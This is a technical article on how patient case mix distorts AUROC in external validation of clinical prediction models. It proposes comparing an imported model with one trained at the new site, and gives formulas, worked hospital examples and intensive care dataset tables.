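# Case mix in the external validation of clinical prediction models, and the use of locally trained models as a benchmark

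## What an external validation score does and does not show

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that estimates a patient's risk from the patient's characteristics. This may be the risk of having a disease now or the risk of a future event, such as death within 30 days. Most older models are regression equations, and a growing number of models are machine-learning systems such as neural networks. Doctors use prediction models to help decide, for instance, whom to test further and whom to treat.

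In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) built a small prediction model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, from the records of 1,295 primary-care patients. The model starts at −5.02 and adds a weight for each of eight features that the patient has. The weights include 0.71 for being male, 0.67 for having no leg injury, 1.15 for a difference of at least 3 cm between the calves, and 2.43 for an abnormal D-dimer (a blood test used to rule out clots). Statisticians call the total the linear predictor, and a standard formula converts it into a risk between 0% and 100%. A patient with these four features and none of the others has a total of −0.06 and a risk of 49%. If the D-dimer is normal, the total is −2.49 and the risk is 8%.

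The model's weights come from patients at one place, the development site. A hospital elsewhere needs to know whether those weights also work for its own patients, and validation studies are done to find out.

### Internal and external validation

A model tends to score well on the patients it was trained on because fitting picks up chance patterns along with real ones. This overfitting can be severe in small datasets. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew samples from a trial of 20,207 injured patients and built a model on each to predict death within 28 days. Ten of the fourteen predictors were pure noise. A model built on the whole trial scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models built on small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1 on those same samples.

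Internal validation deals with this by estimating how the model would do on new patients from the population it was developed in. In cross-validation, a common method, researchers divide the data into, say, ten groups, build the model on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each group has been used for testing.

External validation tests a finished model on a different dataset, usually from another hospital or a later period. The source of that dataset is called the external site. Researchers apply the original equation without refitting it and compare its predictions with what happened, as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) explains. Such studies are still relatively rare in biomedical AI, according to the 2026 review *From bedside to bench*, so a hospital may have only one or two to rely on.

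### AUROC and calibration

Most validation studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) first. For yes/no outcomes, it is the same as the c-statistic. It is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a random patient with the outcome than for a random patient without it. With a handful of patients, one can calculate it by counting the pairs that the model ranks correctly.

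Suppose a model predicts risk for five people with a suspected clot. It gives risks of 60% and 20% to the two who turn out to have one, and 30%, 10% and 5% to the three who don't. Matching each patient who has a clot with each patient who doesn't makes six pairs. The patient at 60% has a higher predicted risk than all three patients without a clot, while the patient at 20% has a higher predicted risk than two of them but not the one at 30%. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half.) What counts as a high AUROC depends on the field. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might be high in a field with strong predictors and 0.6 in a field where prediction is hard.

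This count depends only on the order of the risks. If the model had halved all five risks, the AUROC would still be 0.83, although the two sets of risks can't both be right. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which the AUROC doesn't measure. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about 10 of them should have the outcome. If 20 do, the model understates the risk for that group.

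A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated for some patients. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its AUROC was 0.81, and its predicted risks were accurate up to about 15% but too high above 20%. These overestimates may do little harm, since patients at high and very high risk would probably get the same treatment, but the AUROC alone would not have revealed them.

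### Case mix

Case mix is the distribution of patient characteristics and outcomes at a site. A general practitioner and a specialist hospital may both manage patients at risk of heart disease, but the hospital will see more high-risk ones. Even if patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both sites, a model's AUROC can differ between the sites.

Two hypothetical wards have 200 patients each, and a model's predicted risks are exactly right on both. On the first ward, age and severity vary widely, and the model gives half the patients a risk of 10% and the other half 50%. On the second, nearly all patients are similar in age and severity, and the model gives half a risk of 25% and the other half 35%. On each ward, 60 patients have the outcome (10 + 50 on the first, 25 + 35 on the second) and 140 do not, so there are 8,400 possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and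 one without.

| | First ward (varied patients) | Second ward (similar patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks, half the ward each | 10% and 50% | 25% and 35% |
| Pairs in the right order | 4,500 | 2,625 |
| Tied pairs, each counting half | 3,400 | 4,150 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The same model is perfectly calibrated on both wards. The patients on the second ward are harder to tell apart, and adjusting the model's weights would not change that without a new predictor that separates them.

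Simulations and real data both show that a model's AUROC tends to be higher in populations whose patients vary more. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated validating a model in a new population where its one predictor had the same effect on the outcome but varied a quarter less between patients. The median AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, describe an analysis of a coronary heart disease model across many studies, in which the AUROC was about 0.05 higher for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. Differences of that size often determine which of two published models looks better.

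The AUROC need not change when the outcome becomes more or less common. Take the five clot patients again and add an exact copy of each of the three without a clot. The outcome is now rarer (two in eight instead of two in five), but 10 of the 12 pairs are in the right order, which is still 0.83. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that the AUROC stays the same when only the outcome's frequency changes and the mix of characteristics stays the same both among patients with the outcome and among those without it. A model that was well calibrated before such a change generally isn't afterward. In practice, frequency and characteristics usually shift together, so this result is more a guide to which part of a shift affects the AUROC than a reason to expect a stable score.

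Hospitals differ in more than case mix. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, note that two hospitals may define the outcome differently, use different codes for the same laboratory test, or order the test in different circumstances. Predictor effects can also change, meaning that a characteristic relates to the outcome more strongly at one site than at the other. These differences can make the model wrong for the new site, whereas a narrower range of patients can lower a model's score even when the model is entirely right.

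### Reproducibility and transportability

How much an external validation tests depends on who the new patients are. If they closely resemble the development patients, the study tests reproducibility, which is whether the model does as well on more people of the same kind. If they differ, it tests transportability, which is whether the model works on people of a different kind. A dataset from another hospital is external in both cases, so readers can't tell from the term "external validation" which of the two a study tested.

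Debray and colleagues tested their clot model on three further datasets. In the first, also from primary care, the mix of patient characteristics was nearly the same as in the development data, and the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.76. They interpreted this as a test of reproducibility. The patients in the other two datasets differed more from the development patients, and their predicted risks were more spread out. The AUROC rose to 0.82 and 0.85 in these datasets. They had expected a rise because of the wider spread, and concluded that the model's transportability appeared reasonable, though its predicted risks in the third dataset were too low and needed correcting.

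That conclusion may well be right, but the higher AUROCs are weak evidence for it, because a wider spread of patients would raise the AUROC of almost any sensible clot model. To judge whether 0.85 is a good result in the third dataset, one would want to compare it with the AUROC that a model fitted to those patients could achieve.

### The usual reading and what it leaves out

Published validations seldom make that comparison. They usually take a stable score as evidence that the model transfers. A 2026 study of lung inflammation after radiotherapy, *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, is typical. Its local model had an AUROC of 0.708 in the development cohort and 0.718 in 100 outside patients, and the study reports that discrimination "was preserved". It also reports that the model overestimated the outside patients' risk. With so few patients, the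 95% confidence interval for the outside AUROC ran from 0.576 to 0.831, so the true value could be not far above chance or well above the development figure.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe two common versions of this reading. A model passes the first if the confidence interval of the new AUROC includes the original value, and the second if the new AUROC exceeds a target such as 0.7 or 0.8. They say such criteria "lack scientific underpinning". The radiotherapy model would pass the first, and also the second if the target were 0.7.

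Both rules leave out how well any model could have done at the new site. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, published in 2017, compares risk models across populations. One model scored 0.663 in the population where it was built. In a second population it scored 0.770, but the model built there scored 0.789. In a third it scored 0.804, and the local model did no better. In a fourth it scored 0.531, against the local model's 0.632. The study scored each local model on the same data used to build it, which favors the local models to some degree. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.770 and the 0.804 could not tell that the model fell short of the local one in the second population but not in the third.

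Comparing a model's AUROC where it was developed with its AUROC elsewhere is subject to confounding, because the patients differ. Comparing two surgeons' death rates is similarly misleading if one of them operates on sicker patients, because the difference mixes the surgeons' skill with their patients' health. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for performance measures in general, one summary number captures both the model's predictive ability and the effect of differences between the populations.

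An external validation score can mislead in either direction. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external validation. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the apparent decline came from testing the models on patients who were more like one another. The choice of site also matters a great deal. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, a single model for patients with one type of brain hemorrhage had an AUROC of 0.52 in one cohort and 0.84 in another, so a team with access to only one of them could have reported that the model was useless or that it was excellent. Case mix was among the likely reasons for the difference.

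Separating the two effects takes a third number beside the usual two.

| Score | Where the model was trained | Who it is tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Home score | Development site | Unseen patients from the development site |
| Transfer score | Development site | Patients from the external site |
| Oracle score | External site only | Held-out patients from the external site |

The home score and the transfer score come from the same model tested on different patients. The oracle score comes from a model trained at the new site. If that model and the transferred one are tested on the same held-out patients, their scores differ only because of the model, and both will be higher if those patients are unusually easy to tell apart. The oracle score estimates what was achievable at the site, though the local model can itself be poor if it was trained on few data. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre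 Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting the oracle score whenever there are enough patients, after finding that a sepsis model scored slightly higher at a new site than at home, while a model trained at the new site did clearly better.

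## How a change in patients can cancel a model's errors

A model's AUROC rises when the patients are more varied, as the two wards showed, and falls when the model ranks them less accurately. At a new hospital, these two effects can cancel out exactly. A short calculation gives the size of each effect under a few simplifying assumptions.

### One predictor

Suppose a model uses a single predictor, such as age. Among patients without the outcome, its values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. Each extra unit adds the same amount, b, to the log-odds of the outcome. (The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, and regression models such as the clot model add up their weights on the scale of log-odds.)

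These assumptions determine how the predictor is distributed among patients with the outcome. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome at a value x are proportional to the density of patients with the outcome at x divided by the density of patients without it. If the log-odds rise by b per unit, this ratio is proportional to e^(bx). The curve for patients with the outcome is therefore the bell curve for patients without it, multiplied by e^(bx) and rescaled. The result is another bell curve of the same width, shifted by s²b.

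Now pick one patient at random from each group. The difference between their values is s²b on average. Its standard deviation is s√2, because each patient contributes a variance of s². The AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(s²b / (s√2)) = Φ(sb / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. Austin and Steyerberg (2012) derived this formula in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*. It includes spread and effect only as a product, so a 25% wider spread among patients raises the AUROC exactly as much as a 25% stronger effect. The formula does not include the frequency of the outcome.

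Real predictors rarely follow a perfect bell curve in each group. Austin and Steyerberg simulated 1,600 scenarios in which the predictor was normal in the whole sample instead, and found the formula very accurate for AUROCs up to somewhere between 0.80 and 0.90. They also tested it on 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario, predicting death within 30 days. For age alone, the formula gave 0.790 and the actual AUROC was 0.759. For a model with more than 30 predictors, they applied the formula to the linear predictor and got 0.855, against an actual 0.853. A sum of many predictors tends to be closer to a bell curve than any one of them. This probably explains the better fit and makes the formula more useful for the models that hospitals import.

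### Several predictors

With several predictors, a covariance matrix S replaces the variance s². The matrix lists how much each predictor varies and how each pair varies together. The true local weights form a list b, and by the same argument as before, the predictor averages of patients with the outcome are shifted by Sb.

A model brought in from elsewhere has its own weights, a, and ranks patients by the weighted sum a′x (each characteristic times its weight, added up). Between a random patient with the outcome and a random patient without it, this sum differs by a′Sb on average, with a variance of 2a′Sa. Hence:

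Transfer score = Φ(a′Sb / √(2a′Sa))

A model with the true weights has a = b, and the formula simplifies to:

Best local score = Φ(√(b′Sb / 2))

Under the same assumptions, no other way of combining the predictors can give a higher AUROC than ranking patients by true risk. Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn (2026) give the classical reason in *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations*. The best ranking orders patients by how much more common their characteristics are among people with the outcome than among people without it. This ratio rises and falls with true risk, so ranking patients by true risk puts them in the same order.

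The two formulas differ by a single factor. Let r be the correlation, among patients in the same outcome group, between the imported model's linear predictor and the true one. Then:

Φ⁻¹(transfer score) = r × Φ⁻¹(best local score)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and turns an AUROC back into a position on the bell curve (0.84 becomes about 1). If the weights are in the wrong proportions to each other, r is less than 1, which always lowers the transfer score relative to the best local one. If every weight is half what it should be, r is still 1 and the AUROC is unaffected.

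### A worked example

A development hospital predicts an outcome from age and a blood marker, which are independent and each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The true weights are 0.8 for age and 0.6 for the marker, and the hospital has enough patients that its model has learned them exactly. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the home score is Φ(√(1/2)), or 0.76.

The patients at a second hospital vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.25 on both predictors. The predictors also have different effects there, perhaps because the hospital treats older patients more intensively. The true weights are 0.28 for age and 0.96 for the marker.

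The imported model makes mistakes at this hospital. For example, one patient might be 2 units above average in age and average on the marker, while another is average in age and 1.5 units above average on the marker. The model adds 1.6 to the first patient's log-odds and 0.9 to the second's, so it ranks the first as higher risk. The correct additions are 0.56 and 1.44, which make the second patient higher risk.

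Both sets of weights have squares that sum to 1, and the predictors are independent with equal spread, so r is (0.8 × 0.28) + (0.6 × 0.96) = 0.80. The best local score is Φ(1.25 × 0.707) = Φ(0.884), or 0.81. The transfer score is Φ(0.80 × 0.884) = Φ(0.707), or 0.76, the same as at home. The two scores match because the wider spread multiplies the number inside Φ by 1.25, the wrong weights multiply it by 0.80, and 1.25 × 0.80 = 1.

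At a third hospital, the predictors have the same effects as at the development hospital, so the model is exactly right. But the patients vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and the model's score falls to Φ(0.75 × 0.707), or 0.70. Nieboer and colleagues saw a similar fall when they reduced the variation among their simulated patients by a quarter.

| | Development hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
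|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each predictor | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| True weights (age, marker) | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.28, 0.96 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| Correlation r | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| AUROC of the development model | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Best possible AUROC | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The second hospital could do better with other weights, but the third could not get a better ranking from these two predictors. Someone who compares each score with the home score would still accept the model at the second hospital and reject it at the third.

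The oracle gap is the oracle score minus the transfer score. If a local model came close to the best possible one, the gap would be about 0.05 at the second hospital and zero at the third. The amount of model error that a steady score can hide depends on r. The next table starts from the same home score of 0.76 and shows how much extra spread would keep the transfer score at that level.

| Correlation r | Extra spread that keeps the score at 0.76 | Best local score | Gap |
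|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 11% | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 25% | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 43% | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Small errors in a model's weights reduce its performance only slightly, and a modest increase in the variety of patients is enough to hide them. Hiding a large error requires far more varied patients, and a difference of that size should be visible in a validation study that reports standard deviations.

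The correlation between predictors also matters. Suppose the second hospital's patients vary no more than the development hospital's, but older patients there tend to have higher marker values, with a correlation of 0.4. The transfer score is again 0.76, and the best local score is 0.78. The correlation raises the score because patients who are high on one predictor are often high on the other, which spreads out their total risk. It also makes the wrong weights less harmful. r rises to 0.91 because a model that gives age too much weight captures some of the marker's information through age. A table of patient characteristics that lists each predictor separately would not show this difference between the hospitals.

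In the original example, the true log-odds at the second hospital rise by only 0.8 for each rise of 1.0 that the model predicts, so its high risks tend to be too high and its low risks too low. This miscalibration is a sign of the problem, but it disappears if the standard deviations stay at 1, the predictors stay independent, and the true weights are 0.35 and 1.2, which are the second hospital's weights made 25% larger. The model's linear predictor then has exactly the same distribution as at the development hospital, both among patients with the outcome and among those without it. If the outcome is also equally common, the model's AUROC and calibration are exactly the same at both hospitals, yet the best local score has an AUROC of 0.81. No statistic that uses only the predicted risks and the outcomes could reveal the shortfall, because those are distributed identically at the two hospitals.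 Detecting it requires the predictors themselves, which can be used, for example, to train a local model.

### Simulated populations

*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* shows the same pattern in simulated populations. Each population had 100,000 people, 20% of whom had the disease, and two normally distributed predictors. The researchers fitted a logistic regression in each population and tested it in all the others. For 16 populations, they set the predictors' effects, along with their spread and correlation across the whole population. For another nine, they set the predictors' averages, spread and correlation separately for people with and without the disease, which is closer to the derivation above.

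With so many people and only two predictors, overfitting is negligible, so each local model's score is close to the best possible for a regression of this form. In all five comparisons below, the model scored higher in the new population than in the one where it was developed.

| Main differences in the new population | Home score | Transfer score | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predictors 0.4 instead of 0.2, same effects | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
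| Odds ratio of the second predictor 3 instead of 1.2 | 0.629 | 0.728 | 0.789 |
| Second predictor varies three times as much, higher correlation, both odds ratios 1.5 instead of 1.2 | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Correlations within both disease groups negative instead of positive | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.795 |
| Second predictor separates the groups far better | 0.676 | 0.811 | 0.922 |

(An odds ratio of 1.2 means that each extra unit multiplies the odds by 1.2.)

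In the first row, only the patients changed. The AUROC changed, but the local model did no better than the old one. The third row has the largest rise, from 0.575, barely better than chance, to 0.810, and again there was no gap between the models. The effects of both predictors had grown by the same proportion, so the old weights still ranked people correctly. But those weights were less than half as large as they should have been, so the predicted risks would have been badly off. An oracle gap in AUROC therefore detects only some changes in predictor effects.

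The last row is the most troubling. A validation study would report a rise of 0.135, probably as a success, even though a local model would have scored a further 0.111 higher. The imported model gave the two predictors equal weight, but in the new population nearly all the information was in the second, which had an odds ratio of 7.23 against 1.05 for the first. The formulas above reproduce both scores to three decimals, with r at about 0.62. They are also reasonably accurate for the second row, where the predictors don't quite meet the assumptions. There they give a transfer score of 0.74, compared with 0.728 in the simulation.

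The study set its correlations between −0.2 and 0.4 and left out interactions and nonlinear effects, so it doesn't show how often real hospitals resemble the second row more than the first.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

So far, the changes in the patients' spread and the predictors' effects were chosen to suit each example. Van Amsterdam uses a causal definition of case mix to explain which changes to expect. Under this definition, case mix shifts when the causes become more or less common but the mechanism that turns causes into effects stays the same.

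In prognosis, the patient's characteristics are typically causes of the outcome. For example, age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack. A model that gives the right risk for each kind of patient stays calibrated when the proportions of those patients change, but its AUROC changes, as it did between the two wards.

For a diagnosis, the causal direction is typically reversed, because the disease is already there and causes the symptoms and test results that the model uses. Sites differ in how common the disease is, but diseased patients look the same everywhere, and so do healthy ones. This is the shift described earlier, in which the AUROC holds but the calibration fails. If a disease affects 20% of patients at one site and 50% at another, the overall odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1. Every patient's odds should therefore be four times as high at the second site, so a patient there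 who gets a 20% risk from a model developed at the first site has a risk of 50%.

van Amsterdam illustrates this with simulated screening, general practice and hospital settings. To put numbers on the prognostic case, one can use a result from Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, who express the best possible AUROC in terms of true risks alone. Their formula amounts to this: take the average difference in true risk between two randomly chosen patients, divide it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the overall frequency of the outcome, and add one half. (On the two hypothetical wards described earlier, it gives the same 0.74 and 0.56 as counting pairs.)

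| Setting | Prognosis: average risk | Prognosis: best AUROC | Diagnosis: disease frequency | Diagnosis: best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9% | 0.70 | 20% | 0.76 |
| General practice | 33% | 0.65 | 33% | 0.76 |
| Hospital | 33% | 0.61 | 50% | 0.76 |

In the prognostic simulation, the average risk is the same in general practice and in the hospital, but the AUROC is lower in the hospital because its patients' risks lie closer together.

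Real models provide some evidence for the account. Van Amsterdam reanalyzed 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models and measured how much each AUROC had changed, relative to how far the original was above chance. The changes varied about 8.2 times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). The difference is in the predicted direction, but only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic, so a few unusually stable diagnostic models could produce much of it. The data had no usable measure of calibration, so the prediction about calibration remains untested.

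The causal directions are also more mixed in practice. Many diagnostic models combine risk factors such as age, which precede the disease, with symptoms, which follow from it. Sometimes a third factor causes both the predictor and the outcome, as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. A change in how many patients smoke then alters both the AUROC and the calibration of a model that predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers. And the sick patients at a referral hospital may be more severely ill than those at a general practice, which changes the distribution of their test results too.

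Treatment and unmeasured patient characteristics also differ between hospitals, which is a problem for prognostic models. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of surgical cohorts, names both as likely reasons why patients with the same measured characteristics can have different risks at different centers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found a sign of this when they matched patients at one external hospital to the development patients on their predictors, and the model still performed differently than it had where it was developed. They suggest that patients with the same characteristics had different outcomes at the external hospital, which matching or reweighting on those characteristics could not correct.

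van Amsterdam draws practical advice from the account. If a prognostic model's AUROC changes at a new site, this is to be expected and no reason for alarm, whereas a marked change in calibration deserves investigation. The paper also argues that a model is more convincingly robust if one of the two measures changes and the other holds than if both hold, since stability in both suggests that the sites hardly differed.

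The first piece of advice fits the third hospital in the worked example, where the AUROC fell to 0.70 although nothing was wrong. The second is riskier. At the second hospital the AUROC stayed at 0.76 and the calibration changed, which is the pattern a sound diagnostic model should show. If the model were diagnostic, its users could easily take this as evidence of robustness and correct only the calibration, leaving the wrong weights in place. In the variant with weights of 0.35 and 1.2, both measures stay the same although the predictors have quite different effects. Van Amsterdam's conclusions are valid when only the distribution of the causes has changed, but the AUROC and calibration can't establish that. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) makes the general point that a statistical description of a shift can leave its cause ambiguous.

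### When only the patients change

If one of these pure shifts occurs, a correctly specified model has no oracle gap in AUROC. A model is correctly specified if its form can express the true relationship between patient characteristics and risk. This result also assumes that there were enough development data to learn that relationship, and that the development site had every kind of patient found at the new site.

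In the prognostic case, such a model gives each patient at the development site the correct risk. Patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at the new site, so the model is correct there too and ranks patients by true risk. No other ranking has a higher AUROC, whatever the mix of patients. A local model could at best match this AUROC, and with limited data would probably do slightly worse.

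In the diagnostic case, the predicted risks at the new site are all wrong in the same way. Sewak and colleagues write the log-odds of disease as the sum of two terms. One depends only on how common the disease is, and the other only on how the patient's characteristics are distributed among diseased and healthy people. If the disease becomes more or less common, the first term changes, which adds the same constant to everyone's log-odds. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same and is still the best possible, so a local model would have better calibration but no better AUROC.

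Real models are usually simplifications, and the argument can fail for them. Suppose that at every hospital, patients with an infection have a 10% risk of dying if their temperature is normal, 30% if they have a fever and 40% if their temperature is unusually low. A model has a single weight for temperature, so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as temperature goes up.

At the development hospital, half the patients have a normal temperature and half have a fever. The model learns that risk rises with temperature, which is correct for these patients, and scores 0.66. At the new hospital, half the patients have a normal temperature and half have a low one. The model ranks these two groups in the wrong order and scores 0.30, which is worse than guessing. A local model of the same form learns that risk falls as temperature rises, and scores 0.70. The oracle gap is 0.40, even though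 no patient's risk depends on which hospital they are in.

The example is extreme, but milder versions are likely wherever a model uses a straight line to approximate a curve. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the problem more generally. An overly simple model may fit well only in some ranges of the predictors, and the development patients determine which ranges. The paper recommends giving more weight in training to the patients who most resemble those at the new site. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that ordinary fitting is already close to the best possible method if the model has the right form. Reweighting is worthwhile when the form is wrong, because ordinary fitting can then settle on the wrong coefficients for the new patients however much development data there is,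 while a reweighted fit finds the best coefficients that the form allows.

Under a diagnostic shift, a misspecified model's transfer score is the same as its home score, and the best possible score doesn't change either. Any shortfall at the new site therefore already existed at home, and it can be large. *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) gives a version of the AUROC formula for groups that vary to different degrees. If diseased and healthy patients have the same average values and differ only in spread, every weighted sum of the predictors has an AUROC of 0.5, even though a model that flagged both unusually high and unusually low values could tell many of them apart. A flexible local model would reveal a gap, but the move to a new hospital would not have caused it.

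The way a hospital's departments combine can also hide an oracle gap or make one appear. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compares two fixed scores across groups whose proportions change while everything within each group stays the same. In one example with three groups, the first score ranks people perfectly within each group but puts nearly everyone in one group above everyone in the next, whether or not they have the outcome. The second score has an AUROC of 0.708 in every mix. The first score's AUROC is 0.75 in an equal mix of any two groups and 0.667 in an equal mix of all three, so it does better than the second score in each group and each pair, but worse when all three are combined.

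Such reversals also occur outside constructed examples. The same researchers compared 595 pairs of methods for judging how uncertain a language model's answers are. In 66 of these comparisons, one method performed better on all four tasks but worse on some mixture of them. Similarly, an imported model could rank patients better than the local one in each department of a hospital and still have the lower AUROC across the hospital. If doctors use the predictions only to compare patients within a department, the comparison within departments is the relevant one.

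## Training and reading an oracle model

A hospital can estimate its best possible AUROC by training a model on its own records. It can't calculate that score from a formula because it never knows the true weights for its patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained models on four intensive care datasets and tested each model on all four, so their tables contain home, transfer and oracle scores for every pair of datasets.

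### Four intensive care datasets

The records cover adult intensive care stays in three countries between 2003 and 2019. Each percentage in the table is out of the stays eligible for that outcome.

| Dataset | Hospitals | Stays | Died in intensive care | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb (Netherlands) | 1 | 20,636 | 15.8% | 18.6% | 4.2% |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | 1 | 32,338 | 8.2% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
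| eICU (United States) | 208 | 182,774 | 5.5% | 37.9% | 4.7% |
| MIMIC-IV (United States) | 1 | 75,652 | 7.3% | 41.7% | 5.6% |

The researchers trained neural networks to predict three outcomes. The networks for death in intensive care made one prediction per stay, after 24 hours. Those for acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and sepsis (organ dysfunction due to an infection) made a new prediction every hour about the next six hours. All the networks used the same 52 features: age, sex, height, weight and 48 measurements that change during a stay, most of them vital signs and laboratory tests. The features did not include drugs, procedures or other illnesses.

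Hourly predictions change what the AUROC measures. For kidney injury and sepsis, the researchers counted the six hours on either side of onset as positive, then stopped following the patient. The AUROC for these outcomes is therefore the probability that a random positive hour gets a higher predicted risk than a random negative hour, and a patient with a long stay counts many times.

The researchers set aside 20% of each dataset for testing and ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, using the held-out fifth in each round to decide when to stop training. They tried ten random combinations of settings, such as the number of layers, and kept the one with the lowest average error on the held-out fifths. They then scored the resulting models on the test data of all four datasets. They did this for gated recurrent networks, temporal convolutional networks and transformers.

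### A steady sepsis score

The sepsis model trained on eICU records from more than 100 hospitals had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, which came from a new hospital. A model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 on the same MIMIC-IV test data, so the oracle gap is 0.055. Without this comparison, most readers would conclude that the eICU model transfers well, because its AUROC did not fall at the new hospital. A shortage of development data is unlikely to explain the gap, because eICU had 123,864 stays eligible for the sepsis task and MIMIC-IV had 67,056.

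These three scores come from the paper's discussion and don't exactly match any row of its supplementary tables. The journal version of the study, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2024), gives 0.749 and 0.824 as the lowest and highest home scores for sepsis, which agrees with the discussion. The gap is between 0.05 and 0.06 whichever figures one uses, so the discrepancy makes little difference here.

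| Source of the figures | Home (eICU) | Transfer (eICU to MIMIC-IV) | Oracle (MIMIC-IV) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.824 | 0.055 |
| Tables, gated recurrent network | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.816 | 0.052 |
| Tables, temporal convolutional network | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.824 | 0.053 |
| Tables, transformer | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.056 |

### Splitting a change in score into two parts

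The oracle score divides the usual comparison into two differences:

home − transfer = (home − oracle) + (oracle − transfer)

The left side is the fall in score that a validation study normally reports. The first term on the right, home minus oracle, compares two models, each tested at the site where it was trained. It is positive if the outcome is harder to predict at the new site and negative if it is easier. The second term, oracle minus transfer, is the oracle gap.

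For the sepsis model, the equation is −0.020 = −0.075 + 0.055. Sepsis was easier to predict on MIMIC-IV by 0.075, but the imported model's performance improved by only 0.020. The pattern was similar at the hospital with the wrong weights in the worked example, where 0 = −0.05 + 0.05. Prediction was easier there by 0.05, but the model's performance did not improve.

A fall in score can also overstate how poorly a model transfers. In the tables for gated recurrent networks, the model trained on MIMIC-IV to predict death scored 0.869 on MIMIC-IV and 0.816 on AUMCdb, a fall of 0.053. But the model trained on AUMCdb scored only 0.839 there, which is already 0.030 below 0.869. The imported model was 0.023 below the local one, so poor transfer accounts for less than half of the fall.

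That share is quite uncertain. With transformers, 0.038 of the 0.058 fall lies outside the gap, which supports the same conclusion. With temporal convolutional networks, however, the gap accounts for 0.038 of the 0.063 fall, so most of the fall is due to the model. AUMCdb's test data also include only about 330 deaths, so each score there has a margin of error of almost 0.03 by a standard approximation. The standard errors in the paper's tables are much smaller, but they reflect only the variation between the five training rounds. I trust the finding that a good part of the fall has nothing to do with the model, but not the exact proportion.

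The next table applies the equation to five of the transfers, all with gated recurrent networks.

| Outcome and direction | Home | Transfer | Oracle | Home − transfer | Home − oracle | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, eICU to MIMIC-IV | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.816 | −0.023 | −0.075 | 0.052 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV to eICU | 0.816 | 0.697 | 0.741 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 0.044 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV to AUMCdb | 0.869 | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
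| Kidney injury, AUMCdb to eICU | 0.885 | 0.675 | 0.875 | 0.210 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Kidney injury, MIMIC-IV to AUMCdb | 0.876 | 0.884 | 0.885 | −0.008 | −0.009 | 0.001 |

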